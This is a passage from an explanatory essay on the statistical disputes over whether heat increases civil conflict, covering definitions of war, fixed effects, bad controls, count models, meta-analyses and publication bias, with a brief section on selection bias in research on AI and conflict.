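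|---|---|
| Years with at least 1,000 deaths (the 2009 paper) | 1991, 1992 |
| All years of a war that kills at least 1,000 in total | 1990–1993 |
| First year of a war that kills at least 1,000 in total | 1990 |
| Years with at least 25 deaths | 1990–1993 |
| First year with at least 1,000 deaths | 1991 |

If 1990 was mild and 1991 was hot, this war began in a hot year under the last definition but not under the third. Both are reasonable ways to date the outbreak of a major war.

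Buhaug called the 2009 definition unorthodox and narrow. Burke's team replied that researchers had long used a threshold of 1,000 deaths. They also preferred it because heat could, in theory, turn a small war into a large one by ruining harvests and making it more attractive to join a rebellion. A study that looks only at when wars start would miss that escalation.

With updated data, Burke and colleagues found an effect of 3.5 points for years with at least 1,000 deaths and 3.4 points for the first such year. For years with at least 25 deaths, the effect was 1.4 points, with a standard error (a measure of statistical uncertainty) of 3.7. They accepted that the link with small wars was weaker but said small wars were a different question.

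That defence is fair, but it narrows the claim. The evidence links heat to years of heavy fighting but gives little reason to think that heat starts civil wars. The 2009 result could therefore reflect the severity of wars as much as their frequency, the same distinction used earlier for catastrophe.

### Baselines and standard deviations

War is also much more common under some definitions than others. In the African data, a country has about a 0.25 probability of ongoing civil conflict in a given year, but only a 0.012 probability of an outbreak of major civil war. If heat adds one percentage point to each, the first rises by 4% and the second by 83%. Burke, Hsiang and Miguel (2014), in *Climate and Conflict*, call such comparisons "apples-to-oranges".

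A second problem is that a change of 1°C can be ordinary or extreme. It is small for the average temperature of an American county over a week, but enormous for that of an African country over a year. Burke, Hsiang and Miguel therefore convert each result into the effect per standard deviation:

$\beta_{\text{standardised}} = \beta_{\text{reported}} \times \dfrac{\sigma(\text{climate})}{\text{average probability of conflict}}$

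Here $\beta_{\text{reported}}$ is the change in the probability of conflict per unit of the climate variable, and $\sigma(\text{climate})$ is the standard deviation of that variable within a location. If a country's annual temperature has a standard deviation of 0.5°C, the original estimate becomes 0.043 × 0.5 / 0.11, or about a 20% increase in the probability of war per standard deviation.

Researchers can use this formula to pool many studies, but they disagree about what the pooled figure means. The formula puts results in the same units, but riots and civil wars are still different events. It also doesn't justify extrapolating to much larger temperature changes. If the standard deviation is 0.5°C, 2°C of warming is four standard deviations, which may be far outside the range of the data.

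### Are the two sets of results compatible?

Hsiang and Meng (2014), in *Reconciling disagreement over climate–conflict results in Africa*, argued that Buhaug had never tested whether his estimates differed from the original one. They divided each by its baseline and made the comparison. These are the effects of a year that is 1°C hotter, with intervals calculated from their standard errors:

| Definition of war | Baseline | Change in points | Relative change | 95% interval |
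|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years with 1,000+ deaths (original) | 11.0% | +4.3 | +39% | 0% to +78% |
| All years of wars with 1,000+ total deaths | 19.0% | −0.6 | −3% | −25% to +19% |
| First year of wars with 1,000+ total deaths | 1.2% | −0.5 | −41% | −246% to +164% |
| Years with 25+ deaths | 25.4% | +1.5 | +6% | −25% to +37% |
| First year of wars with 25+ deaths | 5.2% | −0.9 | −17% | −115% to +82% |
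| First year of major wars, other dataset | 3.0% | +1.6 | +53% | −102% to +208% |

Hsiang and Meng ran three tests on each of Buhaug's five definitions. The first compared the effect of the current year's temperature, the second the effects of the current and previous years' temperatures together, and the third the effects of all the temperature and rainfall variables. Only one of the 15 tests came close to showing a statistically significant difference, with a p-value of 0.056. If there were no real differences, one or two of 15 p-values would typically fall below 0.10 by chance.

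Buhaug's last set of models was even less precise. The original result implies that 1°C of warming multiplies the risk of war by 1.39. The intervals from the four models all include 1.39, but also values close to zero and values above 500. One has an upper limit of about $10^{40}$. Hsiang and Meng took this as a sign that the models were badly specified.

So Buhaug's evidence was too weak to support a title that cleared climate of blame. But because of the same imprecision, Hsiang and Meng's result does little to support the original paper. They write that their findings "neither confirm nor reject" it. The estimate in the third row of the table is based on only 11 outbreaks and is compatible with almost any effect. Its interval even includes a fall of more than 100%, which is impossible.

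The rows for all years of major wars and for years with at least 25 deaths are more informative because their intervals exclude an increase of 39%. These estimates still don't differ significantly from the original estimate because the original is so uncertain.

O'Loughlin, Linke and Witmer (2014), in *Modeling and Data Choices Sway Conclusions about Climate-Conflict Links*, objected to treating the 2009 paper by Burke's team as the benchmark just because it came first. If Buhaug had published first, the same tests would have shown that the team's finding did not overturn his.

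### Fixed effects and time trends

The 2009 model gives each country its own average, called a fixed effect, so it compares Nigeria in hot years with Nigeria in cool years, and never Nigeria with South Africa. Hotter countries are on average poorer, less democratic and less healthy, so comparing countries with each other could make heat appear to cause wars that had other causes.

Burke's team described Buhaug's first test as a check on whether their own result held up after "increasing the extent of omitted variables bias". Hsiang and Meng tested the assumption that African countries share the same underlying risk of war and strongly rejected it.

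Buhaug objected that fixed effects absorb the differences between countries without explaining them. He wanted to know why some countries have civil wars, and whether climate matters more in countries that exclude some groups from power. He also pointed out that the original model estimates 86 parameters from 98 war years.

Burke's team has the better argument if the aim is to isolate the effect of heat, because nobody can measure every relevant difference between Nigeria and South Africa. Buhaug's count of parameters is a good reason to expect an imprecise answer, but it doesn't make a comparison between countries more reliable.

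Including time trends in a model addresses a similar problem. Temperature and conflict in Africa both generally rose during the period, and two rising series will be correlated even if they are unrelated. The original model therefore uses departures from each country's trend. But Buhaug saw no reason to expect the risk of war to follow a trend of the same shape in every country.

Burke's team responded by trying straight and curved trends, both shared and specific to each country. The effect stayed between 3.5 and 3.7 points, which is good evidence that the shape of the trend did not produce the result. This doesn't address Buhaug's version without trends, because all four of the team's models included a trend. But in a model without trends, the effect of warming can easily be mixed up with the effects of anything else that changed over those two decades.

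Many later studies instead use year fixed effects, which remove whatever affected all countries in a particular year, such as the end of the Cold War.

### Should a study control for income?

Researchers often control for other causes of war by comparing cases in which those causes are equal. This goes wrong if heat affects the thing they hold equal. Suppose heat causes war only by making people poorer. The chance of war is 15% in a poor year and 5% in a better one. Heat raises the share of poor years from 20% to 60%:

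| | Cool years | Hot years |
|---|---|---|
| Share of years that are poor | 20% | 60% |
| Chance of war in a poor year | 15% | 15% |
| Chance of war in a better year | 5% | 5% |
| Overall chance of war | 7% | 11% |

Heat adds 4 percentage points to the risk of war. But a researcher who controls for income compares hot poor years with cool poor years, finds a 15% chance of war in both, and concludes that heat has no effect. Economists call income a "bad control" here because heat causes war by lowering income, so holding income fixed hides the effect.

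A bad control, such as income, can even make heat appear to reduce conflict. If a country is poor in a cool year, something other than heat must have made it poor, perhaps a corrupt government that also provokes rebellion. Hot poor years can then look peaceful compared with cool poor years, because the cool ones are more likely to have a corrupt government.

Using income in these studies raises a further problem, because war itself lowers income. Buhaug used the previous year's income to reduce this problem, but investors who expect a war may leave the country and lower its income before the war begins.

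If AI caused wars by increasing tension between great powers, a study of AI that controlled for that tension would make the same mistake.

Some controls are still justified. Heat in Africa did not cause the end of the Cold War, so controlling for that event hides none of heat's effect and may remove a coincidence. With only 22 years of data, a few hot years could easily coincide with a fall in export prices or a crisis in a neighbouring country. Controls can also help answer a different kind of question. For example, a peacekeeping agency that already knows a country's income could use a model with both income and temperature to find out whether a temperature forecast would improve its predictions. Buhaug was partly interested in this kind of question, since he wanted to know which causes of war deserved policymakers' attention.

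The income control can't be the main reason Buhaug's results differ, because the effect had already disappeared in his second step, which had no such control.

### Place and timing

A study can also divide Africa into small squares instead of countries. *Climate Wars* (Theisen, Holtermann and Buhaug, 2012) did this to test whether drought makes civil war more likely to start nearby, especially where the population is politically marginalised. It found little evidence that drought does. Local risk depended more on marginalisation, infant mortality, population density and distance to a border.

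Studies that compare whole countries and studies that compare grid squares on a map can disagree without either being wrong. A grid shows whether drought and fighting occurred in the same place, which a national average hides. But if drought ruins farmers in one region and they join a rebellion in another, a country-level study can detect the effect while a grid-level study may miss it.

Results also depend on whether a study uses this year's weather, last year's, or both. Burke, Hsiang and Miguel recommend including both and adding the effects together. If a hot year only brings forward a war that would have started the next year anyway, the two effects add up to zero, but a study of the current year alone would report an increase in war. If a bad harvest leads to fighting only months later, that study would underestimate the effect.

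In the 2009 data, the two effects have the same sign. They are 4.3 and 1.3 points with rainfall included, so the heat did not seem to be just changing when wars happened. But the second figure is too uncertain to mean much on its own.

The timing of rainfall was also decisive in a related dispute. *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict* (Ciccone, 2011) re-examined the influential finding that civil conflict follows a fall in rainfall from one year to the next. It showed that the finding came from high rainfall two years before the conflict, not low rainfall the year before, so a return from very wet to normal conditions had looked like a drought.

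The choice of climate data did not explain the disagreement. When Burke's team put Buhaug's climate data into their own model, the effect rose to 6.3 points, or 7.3 with updated war records.

### Conflict events in Somalia

The same kind of dispute has continued with more detailed data. In *A Multilevel Bayesian Approach to Climate-Fueled Migration and Conflict*, Palandri, Concha Larrauri and colleagues (2025) reanalysed a 2014 study in which Jean-François Maystadt and Olivier Ecker argued that drought fuels conflict in Somalia through livestock prices. The data contain monthly counts of violent events in 18 regions from 1997 to 2009, or 2,808 observations. A drought's length is measured as the number of consecutive months that were hotter than normal.

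Palandri and colleagues first reran the original linear model, which had fixed effects for regions, months and each region's seasonal pattern. Each additional hot month was associated with 0.08 more violent events. The original software had miscalculated the standard error, and correcting it raised it from 0.01 to 0.04. This left the estimate about two standard errors from zero instead of about eight.

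Palandri and colleagues then replaced the model's normal distribution with a negative binomial distribution, which is designed for data like counts of conflict events. These counts can't be negative, and most regions have no events in most months, while a few months have many. A linear model with normally distributed errors is better suited to a quantity such as height, which clusters symmetrically around an average. After the change, the climate effects were no longer statistically significant.

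The linear model also adds the same number of events per hot month everywhere, whereas the count model changes the number by a percentage of each region's baseline. If one region of a country has 20 events a month and another has one every two years, a 2% increase adds 0.4 events a month in the first and almost none in the second.

The last change was partial pooling, which gives each region its own estimate of the effect of heat but pulls that estimate towards the average for all regions. The pull is stronger for regions with less data. A single estimate for all of Somalia would hide any differences between regions. Estimating each region separately would make the estimate for Awdal almost meaningless, because Awdal had only one conflict event in 13 years.

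In a simple version, which Hsiang uses to combine studies, the pooled estimate for region $j$ is

$\dfrac{\hat\beta_j / \sigma_j^2 + \mu / \tau^2}{1/\sigma_j^2 + 1/\tau^2}$

where $\hat\beta_j$ is the region's own estimate, $\sigma_j$ its standard error, $\mu$ the average effect across regions, and $\tau$ how much the true effects vary between regions. Suppose the average effect is 2% more conflict per hot month and $\tau$ is 5 points. Two regions each show an effect of 12%. The first has plenty of data and a standard error of 2.5 points, so its pooled estimate is 10%. The second has a standard error of 10 points, and its estimate falls to 4%. In practice, the model estimates the average and the variation from the same data.

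With partial pooling, the average effect in Somalia was about 1% more conflict events per additional hot month, with a standard error of about 2 percentage points. Heat was associated with more conflict in the southern regions of Banaadir, Bay and Gedo, and with less conflict or no clear change elsewhere.

Most of the change in the result came from treating the events as counts. Palandri and colleagues scored each model on how well it predicted observations left out of the fitting. The count distribution improved the score by about 5,200 points, partial pooling across regions by another 28, and pooling across months by 24 more. Partial pooling added little to the score, but it showed the differences between regions.

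The result shows that a linear model can give a misleadingly precise estimate when the data are counts of rare events. Heat could still have an effect in Somalia. The average is compatible with roughly 3% fewer to 5% more events per hot month, and an average near zero could hide a real danger in the south.

### Specification curves and pre-registration

A researcher can study war outbreaks or ongoing wars, set a high or low death threshold, compare countries or grid squares, use this year's weather or last year's, and decide whether to include fixed effects and whether to include trends. These six choices give 64 possible specifications, and choosing whether to include income doubles that to 128. Even an honest researcher may stop testing specifications once a plausible one gives an interesting result.

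A specification curve shows how much an estimate depends on the researcher's choices. The researcher runs every defensible specification and plots the estimates from smallest to largest, with the choices behind each shown underneath. Readers can then see whether the published result is typical and which choices affect the estimate most.

In a similar test in 2010, Buhaug paired each of five definitions of war with each of six measures of climate. In all but one of the 30 combinations, the 95% interval included both positive and negative effects. The exception used the 2009 paper's definition of a war year.

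That makes the original result look unusual, but the number of specifications that agree with a result doesn't show whether it is correct. Several of the 30 combinations use outbreaks so rare that even a large effect would be hard to detect, and all of them draw on the same few decades of African history. If half the specifications include a bad control, those estimates are biased, and the median is no guide to the true effect. Researchers still have to decide which specifications are defensible, and Buhaug and Burke's team disagree about that.

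Pre-registration means publishing the specification before seeing the results. It prevents researchers from choosing a specification for its results, and shows which hypotheses they came up with afterwards. It doesn't fix a bad specification, and it is less useful for historical data, because anyone who studies African civil wars already knows roughly when they happened.

Preregistration works better for data that don't exist yet. If Burke's team had registered their model in 2002 and predicted the same effect for later years, the prediction would have failed. Using a climate dataset that ran to 2008, they found an effect of 4.2 points for the period up to 2002 and −1.2 points for 2003 to 2008, with a standard error of 1.9. They suggest that faster economic growth, more democracy and more peacekeeping may have made African countries less sensitive to heat. That is plausible, but they proposed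 it after seeing the result. The difference between the two periods is only borderline statistically significant, so these data can't establish whether the link weakened or was never as strong as it first appeared.

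## Do published studies overstate the effect?

Single studies of climate and conflict are often too imprecise to support firm conclusions, so researchers average the results of many studies in meta-analyses. Averaging reduces random error, but it can't remove an error that the studies share. If researchers write up striking results and abandon the rest, a distortion called publication bias, the average will be too high no matter how many studies it includes.

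### The pooled estimate since 2013

The best-known meta-analyses are three by largely the same team of economists. In the earliest, *Quantifying the Influence of Climate on Human Conflict* (2013), Hsiang, Burke and Miguel gathered 60 studies on subjects ranging from drivers honking in hot weather to the collapse of ancient empires. They included only results that compared a population with itself at different times, and they reanalysed the data from studies that had not done this if they could get them. For 21 studies of modern conflict between groups, such as riots and civil wars, they calculated the effect of a one-standard-deviation change in climate.

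The median effect was 13.6% more conflict. They also calculated an average that gives more weight to precise studies:

$\bar\beta = \dfrac{\sum_j \hat\beta_j / \sigma_j^2}{\sum_j 1/\sigma_j^2}$

Here $\hat\beta_j$ is the estimate from study $j$ and $\sigma_j$ its standard error. Suppose one study finds an effect of 20% with a standard error of 10 points, and another finds 2% with a standard error of 1 point. The simple average is 11%, but the weighted average is only 2.2%, because the more precise study gets a hundred times the weight. For the 21 real studies, the weighted average was 11.1%.

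In 2015 Burke, Hsiang and Miguel published the final version of *Climate and Conflict*, which covered 55 studies. The 2024 update, *New Evidence on the Economics of Climate and Conflict*, drew on a far larger literature and found smaller effects, though still highly significant ones. These are the main figures for conflict between groups:

| Meta-analysis | What the figure measures | Increase per standard deviation |
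|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Median, all climate variables | 13.6% |
| 2013 | Weighted average, all climate variables | 11.1% |
| 2013 | Weighted average, temperature only | 13.2% |
| 2015 | Average, temperature only | 11.3% |
| 2024 | Median, temperature only | about 5% |
| 2024 | Higher temperatures or reduced rainfall | about 2.5% |

The last two rows describe the same paper. Burke, Ferguson and colleagues (2025) gave the 5% figure in a talk with the same title as the update. The 2.5% figure comes from *Does climate change cause conflict*, a post by the International Growth Centre (IGC), a research organisation. It fits a projection in *Climate change and conflict* by Burke, Hsiang and Miguel, three of the update's authors. They expect 4.9% to 9.8% more group conflict by 2050, which is 2.45% multiplied by two and by four. The 2013 paper projected that most inhabited places would warm by two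 to four standard deviations by then.

The 11.3% is an effect of temperature and the 2.5% is an effect of climate more broadly, so the two are not directly comparable. In the talk, the estimate for temperature alone halved, from about 10% in 2013 to about 5%. If the 2.5% is the same kind of average as the 11.1% of 2013, the estimate for all climate variables fell by more than three-quarters. Either fall would change projections greatly. At 13.2% per standard deviation, the same warming would bring 26% to 53% more group conflict by 2050.

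The update covered 80 studies, but that total includes research on crime and self-harm. The talk lists 47 studies of conflict between groups. The 55 studies reviewed in 2015 were a similar mixture.

Even specialists can mix up the units. *The Impact of Climate Change on Conflict* (Koubi, 2025), a review of the field, gives the 2013 result as a 14% increase per 1°C, but the increase was per standard deviation. In a country where annual temperature has a standard deviation of 0.5°C, that is 28% per degree.

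### Why did the estimate fall?

The newer studies must have found much smaller effects than the older ones, unless the update also revised the older estimates. If the original 21 studies still averaged 10% and all 47 counted equally, the 26 newer ones would have to average about 1% to bring the overall average down to 5%. The real calculation uses medians and weights, but the gap between the older and newer studies is probably still large.

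The data may be part of the reason. The update discusses how results change with the size of the areas and the length of the periods that researchers compare. In their talk, Burke, Ferguson and colleagues reported that longer periods and more time lags tend to produce larger effects. If newer studies use shorter periods or fewer lags, they would find smaller effects even if climate mattered as much as before. Studies with detailed data can also carry a lot of weight in the average, because thousands of observations usually give a small standard error.

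People may also have become less sensitive to heat. According to the same talk, high temperatures have a far smaller effect on armed conflict in African countries with higher incomes. Social programmes seem to help too. In Mexico, the link between heat and homicide weakened after the government expanded cash payments to poor families, although Burke and colleagues note that the link returned to its original strength over the following five years.

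Another possible explanation is that the early estimates were too high. A new field often begins with its most striking results, since a small study has to find a large effect to get noticed. Once readers care about the question, later researchers can publish weaker effects. The fall is consistent with both this explanation and the others, and the team doesn't say in its summaries of the update how much each contributed.

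### The quarrel of 2014

Critics had raised this suspicion about the first meta-analysis long before the estimate fell. Halvard Buhaug, who had disputed the original finding on African civil wars, organised a reply with 25 co-authors, including several leading researchers on civil war. In *One effect to rule them all?* (Buhaug, Nordkvelle and colleagues, 2014), they objected that the studies shared data, that the average mixed different kinds of conflict, and that the meta-analysts had selected studies in a way that favoured an effect. They altered the meta-analysis to address some of these problems and concluded that the research so far had produced ["mixed and inconclusive results"].

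Hsiang, Burke and Miguel answered in *Reconciling climate-conflict meta-analyses* (2014).

The objection about shared data is important because many of these studies use the same few decades of African history. If two studies contain the same wars, the second adds less information than it seems to. With $N$ equally precise studies and a correlation $r$ between each pair, the standard error of the average grows by a factor of

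$\sqrt{1 + (N-1)r}$

Buhaug's team gave an example of two studies with a correlation of 0.6. Hsiang and colleagues replied that they had already tested a correlation of 0.7 between every pair of studies, and that the average stayed significant. By the formula, it would be only barely significant. With 21 studies, the standard error rises from 1.3 points to about 5, so the 95% interval around 11.1% runs from roughly 1% to 21%. The 21 studies would contain about as much information as 1.4 independent ones. A correlation of 0.7 is a pessimistic assumption, but a milder one would still make the average much less precise than it looked.

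On mixing different conflicts, the reply pointed out that the 2013 model had let the true effect vary between studies, so the team had not assumed a single effect everywhere. The variation was large, with a standard deviation of 7 points, about two-thirds of the average. The middle 90% of the estimated distribution ran from −5% to 32%. The average is therefore a poor guide to what heat would do in any particular country.

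Most of the reply concerned the altered meta-analysis. Buhaug's team had treated the range containing 95% of the estimated effects as the uncertainty about their average. Hsiang and colleagues illustrated the mistake with 100 people aged 1 to 100, whose mean age has a 95% confidence interval of only 44.7 to 56.3. The range of estimated effects is useful for predicting the effect in a new place, but it can't show whether the average effect is zero.

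The altered program also had a coding error. It searched for a temperature variable named "TI", which was named "ti" in the data, and so dropped a large positive result from East Africa.

The more interesting disagreement was about timing. Buhaug's team had counted only the effect of the previous period's climate, usually the previous year's, whereas most of the original studies emphasised the current period. Hsiang and colleagues reran the analysis on the studies that Buhaug's team had chosen, with these results per standard deviation:

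| Effect counted | All climate variables | Temperature only |
|---|---|---|
| Current period | 10.0% | not given |
| Previous period | 3.9% | 6.0% |
| Both added together | 4.1% | 11.2% |

The combined effect for all variables isn't the sum of the two above it, presumably because the weights on the studies changed. Hsiang and colleagues reported p-values below 0.01 for all these results. But if the uncertainties they list are standard errors, as in the 2013 paper, the 6.0% is only about two standard errors from zero, which would normally give a p-value of about 0.04.

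Adding both periods is the best of the three approaches, because it allows for conflicts that a hot year only brings forward. On that measure, Hsiang's team was right that the critics' own selection of studies still showed an effect. In their reply, they described this result as "in agreement with" their original finding. It has the same sign and is also statistically significant, but 4.1% is well under half of the 11.1% they had published a year earlier, and not far from the 2024 estimates.

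### Eighty missing studies

To answer the charge of biased selection, Hsiang and colleagues assumed that any studies they had overlooked matched the most negative one in their sample, Theisen, Holtermann and Buhaug's study of drought and civil war. They added copies of its result and recalculated the average each time. Five copies reduced the average to 10.4%, and twenty to 8.2%. The effect stopped being significant only after they added more than 80 copies, which would mean they had missed about four-fifths of the literature.

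This is good evidence that they didn't get the result by leaving out a few unfavorable papers. It is much weaker evidence about the size of the effect, since twenty missing studies would have cut the average by a quarter. The number 80 also depends on how precise the copied study was. The standard error of the average stayed at 1.3 points after they added twenty copies, which suggests that each copy had little weight. With simple precision weights, one missing study with an effect of zero and a standard error of 1.3 points would count as much as the original 21 combined and halve the average to about 5.5%.

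The test also misses selection within studies. An author can try several definitions of war or measures of climate and report the one that gives the largest effect. If authors do this, the published estimates are too high even though no study is missing.

Suppose heat has no effect on conflict, and 21 teams each try five specifications and publish only their largest estimate. If every estimate has a standard error of 5 points and each team's five estimates are independent, the published estimates would average about 5.8%, and so would the meta-analysis. In the copying test, it would then take more than 130 added studies that found exactly zero to make that average insignificant. The test would appear to rule out bias even though bias had produced the entire result. Real specifications use overlapping data, so their estimates are similar and the exaggeration would be smaller, but the copying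 test would still not detect it.

Hsiang's team had a partial defence, because in 2013 they reran many of the original studies with a common statistical model, and some significant results weakened or disappeared. A common model removes some of the original authors' freedom to choose controls and trends, but they still chose the country, period, type of conflict and climate variable. Buhaug's team had objected that the meta-analysis used the climate variable from each study's main result. Hsiang's team called this "an odd criticism", because a meta-analysis is supposed to summarise main results. But if authors choose their main result after seeing which variable shows an effect, a summary of those results will be biased too.

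### Tests for publication bias

Researchers can check for publication bias with a funnel plot, which shows each study's estimate against its precision. Precise studies should cluster near the true effect, and imprecise ones should scatter widely on both sides, so the points form a funnel. If small studies with weak or negative results are never published, one side of the funnel's wide end will be empty.

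A funnel plot can be uneven even without publication bias. For example, small studies might find larger effects because they concentrate on places where drought does the most damage.

Another test uses the t-statistic, which is an estimate divided by its standard error. Researchers usually call a result significant if its t-statistic is above about 2. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so if the true effect is the same everywhere, t-statistics should grow at that rate. Suppose the true effect is 4%:

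| Observations | Standard error | Typical t-statistic | Smallest significant estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 points | 1 | 8% |
| 400 | 2 points | 2 | 4% |
| 1,600 | 1 point | 4 | 2% |

About one in six of the smallest studies will find an effect of at least 8% by luck. If journals publish only those, the published small studies will report effects at least twice the true size, with t-statistics just above 2 instead of around 1. It is therefore suspicious if t-statistics barely rise with sample size across a literature. Comparing t-statistics with sample size can also detect some selection within studies, because an author with noisy data is more likely to find a large estimate.

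In 2013, Hsiang, Burke and Miguel tested for bias by comparing t-statistics with sample sizes. They found no systematic evidence of strong bias, either in absolute terms or compared with other social sciences. That is somewhat reassuring, but a test on so few studies could easily miss a moderate bias. Sample size is also hard to define here, because dividing a map of Africa into thousands of squares doesn't produce thousands of independent observations when neighbouring squares share the same weather and conflicts.

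They offered other reasons to doubt that bias explained their result. They included working papers, which journal editors had not yet accepted or rejected. Including them addresses bias from editors' preferences, but not from researchers who drop a project when it finds nothing. They also suggested that by 2013 there were so many positive findings that a contrary one might be easier to publish. That is possible, but they had no direct evidence.

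They also argued that many authors were studying something else and used the weather only as a tool, and so had little stake in its effect. But some of these authors had more of a stake than that. For example, an economist who uses rainfall to study whether poverty causes war has no finding to report unless rainfall is related to war.

The consistency of the results is also weaker evidence than it appears. All 27 modern temperature estimates in the 2013 paper linked warmer conditions to more conflict. If temperature had no effect and the estimates were independent, the odds against this would be about 134 million to one. But the estimates shared data, and discarding negative results would produce the same agreement.

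Some null results are published. Koubi cites a study of fifteen large American cities over fourteen years in which 94% of the correlations between temperature and crime were insignificant. Palandri and colleagues observe that reviews of the whole literature find mixed evidence, while those based on natural experiments in economics tend to find that climate increases conflict. Economists have good reasons to prefer natural experiments, but studies that share a method can also share its errors. The early average probably overstated the effect somewhat, given the fall since 2013 and the sensitivity of individual studies, but the published tests don't show by how much.

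### Which countries get studied

Accurate studies can also mislead as a group if researchers choose unusual places to study. In *Sampling bias in climate–conflict research*, Adams, Ide and colleagues (2018) estimated that countries with more than 1,000 battle deaths were mentioned in the research almost three times as often as less violent ones, holding other factors constant. They also found that research concentrated on a few accessible regions. They argued that the field therefore overstates the link between climate and conflict and can't explain why so many places stay peaceful when their climate worsens.

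Researchers who start with wars and look back for droughts can seriously overstate the effect of drought. Suppose 100 countries have a drought and 100 do not, and ten countries in each group go to war, so drought makes no difference to the risk of war. A researcher who studies only the twenty countries at war will still find that half of them had a drought beforehand, and could write ten persuasive case studies linking drought to war.

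The meta-analyses mostly avoid this mistake, because their studies compare wet and dry or hot and cool years in the same place, including years of peace. But their results may not hold in other places. Koubi describes a 2020 study by Eberle and colleagues in which 1°C of warming raised the likelihood of conflict by 54% in areas where farmers and herders live side by side, and by 17% in other areas. Even if both estimates are correct, a literature that studied mainly areas with both groups would greatly exaggerate the effect in the average place.

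According to Political Violence at Glance's *The Sophomore Curse*, Solomon Hsiang objected that the paper by Adams's team hinted at a "bias boogeyman" without showing that any earlier study was wrong or how the bias would affect the findings. He was right that counting countries can't reveal an error in an estimate. But correct estimates can still come from an unrepresentative sample of the world, and the 2013 paper had projected its average onto almost every inhabited region.

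Hendrix and Poinsatte (2019), in *Reassessing Sampling Bias in Climate-Conflict Research*, revisited the question with a broader measure of researchers' attention, based on Google Scholar searches of leading journals. This is a better test of whether the whole field neglects certain countries. To use either count to correct the pooled estimate, we would also need to know how much smaller the effect of climate is in the neglected countries.

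### Selection in research on AI and conflict

Research on AI and conflict has not produced a set of comparable effect estimates, so nobody can draw a funnel plot or test whether t-statistics rise with sample size. The kinds of selection these methods are used to detect could still affect the research, and the evidence is stronger for some kinds than for others.

Alarming scenarios are plausibly easier to publish, though this is not documented. A simulation in which chatbots start a nuclear war makes a better headline than one in which they negotiate, and a researcher might abandon the duller version. But some published work points the other way. Jensen and colleagues reported low rates of recommended nuclear use, and Lamparth and colleagues reported a null result on the accuracy of AI weapons. Selection may be stronger in what people quote, since someone who wants a frightening number can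 cite Payne's games and ignore the milder results.

There is better evidence that particular works neglect AI's stabilising effects. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen said they deliberately set AI's benefits aside. None of the crisis simulations by Rivera, Payne, Jensen and their colleagues tested whether an AI adviser could help human officials notice a false alarm or find a compromise. Clarke and Whittlestone discuss such benefits, as does the OpenAI paper by Pruet and colleagues, but neither work measures them. A count of the whole field, like the one Adams's team made for climate, would show whether these examples are typical.

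Leaving out the ways AI could prevent war biases estimates of added risk upwards. If researchers study five ways AI could start a war and no ways it could prevent one, their total can only be zero or positive. Historical cases won't easily correct this bias, because a war that AI helped to start leaves a record, while a crisis that ended early because of better intelligence may never become public.

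Surveyed experts may also be unusually worried, because people who think AI could cause a catastrophe have more reason to specialise in the subject and to answer a survey about it. Suppose, as an invented example, that 200 of 1,000 experts put some risk at 10% and the other 800 put it at 1%, for an average of 2.8%. If 60% of the worried experts respond but only 20% of the others do, the survey average will be 4.9%.

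That mechanism is plausible, but the surveys described so far don't establish it. Brandt and Segal document a different skew, towards North America. They recruited foreign policy experts, who have less reason than AI safety researchers to have entered their field out of concern about AI. Selection could even lower an estimate, because officials and contractors who work on military AI know it well, and many have careers that depend on its being manageable.

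## Can a mechanism be identified?

Even an unbiased estimate of how much heat increases conflict wouldn't show how heat causes the increase. Burke, Hsiang and Miguel compare the problem to car accidents on rainy days. Almost every crash involves a driver's mistake or a mechanical fault, but rain makes crashes more common. An insurer can count the extra crashes without knowing whether slippery roads or poor visibility caused them.

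A mechanism is the chain of intermediate steps by which a cause produces its effect. Burke, Hsiang and Miguel write the total effect of climate on conflict as a sum over every pathway that connects the two:

$\dfrac{d\,\text{conflict}}{d\,\text{climate}} = \sum_i \dfrac{\partial\,\text{conflict}}{\partial\,\text{pathway}_i} \times \dfrac{\partial\,\text{pathway}_i}{\partial\,\text{climate}}$

Each term multiplies the climate's effect on something, such as income, by that thing's effect on conflict. Suppose heat adds 4 percentage points to the risk of war. Lower incomes might add 3 points and shorter tempers 1. Or lower incomes might add 6 points while another effect, perhaps hunger weakening soldiers, subtracts 2. The total is 4 either way, so measuring it can't show which explanation is right.

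The pathways may also increase each other's effects, which would make it hard to estimate how much of the risk comes from each one. *Climate Change, Conflict, and the Risk of Economic Collapse in Africa* (Ferguson, Burke and colleagues, 2025) attributes about 82% of the additional conflict risk it projects to interactions between conflict and economic output.

An aid agency stocking up before a hot season needs to know only the total effect of heat on violence, but a government that wants to prevent the violence needs to know the mechanism so it can decide whether to protect farmers' incomes, strengthen the police or do something else.

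### Three ways to start the same war

Most economists who study the question have focused on income. Burke, Hsiang and Miguel explain the idea with a model by Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel, in which two groups decide whether to attack each other. Suppose each group has a harvest worth 100 this year and land that will yield another 180 in later years. Fighting destroys half of both harvests, and whoever attacks first has a 60% chance of taking everything that remains.

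Peace is then worth 280 to each group. Attacking is worth 60% of 460 (half of two harvests, plus all the land), or 276, so neither attacks. A drought could upset this in several ways:

| Situation | Value of peace | Value of attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Normal year | 280 | 276 |
| Both harvests fall to 80 | 260 | 264 |
| Attacker's chance of winning rises to 62% | 280 | 285 |
| Angry fighters value violence itself at 5 | 280 | 281 |

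In the second row, the drought reduces the value of peace by 20 but the value of attacking by only 12, because the land will recover when the rain returns. If harvests fell by a fifth permanently, both values would fall by a fifth and the peace would hold. In the third row, the drought has weakened one side's defences, perhaps by cutting a government's tax revenue. In the last row, heat has made people more aggressive.

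All three changes lead to war. A researcher who knows only that war followed the drought can't tell which of them was responsible.

### Rain as an instrument

It is hard to isolate the effect of income on conflict by comparing growth with conflict directly, because war also damages the economy and a bad government can cause both poverty and rebellion. *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict: An Instrumental Variables Approach* (Miguel, Satyanath and Sergenti, 2004) uses rainfall as an instrument for economic growth to try to avoid these problems.

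An instrumental variable is something that changes the suspected cause, shares no hidden causes with the outcome, and affects the outcome only through that cause. Rain seemed a suitable instrument because wars don't change the weather and most African farmers depended on rain. The median country south of the Sahara irrigated 1% of its cropland.

The data covered 41 African countries from 1981 to 1999. In 27% of the country-years, a civil conflict killed at least 25 people in battle. When rainfall rose by 10% from one year to the next, economic growth was about 0.49 percentage points higher that year, and conflict was about 1.22 points less likely the year after. If rain affects conflict only through growth, dividing one number by the other gives the effect of growth:

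$\text{effect of growth on conflict} = \dfrac{\text{effect of rain on conflict}}{\text{effect of rain on growth}} \approx \dfrac{-1.22}{0.49} \approx -2.5$

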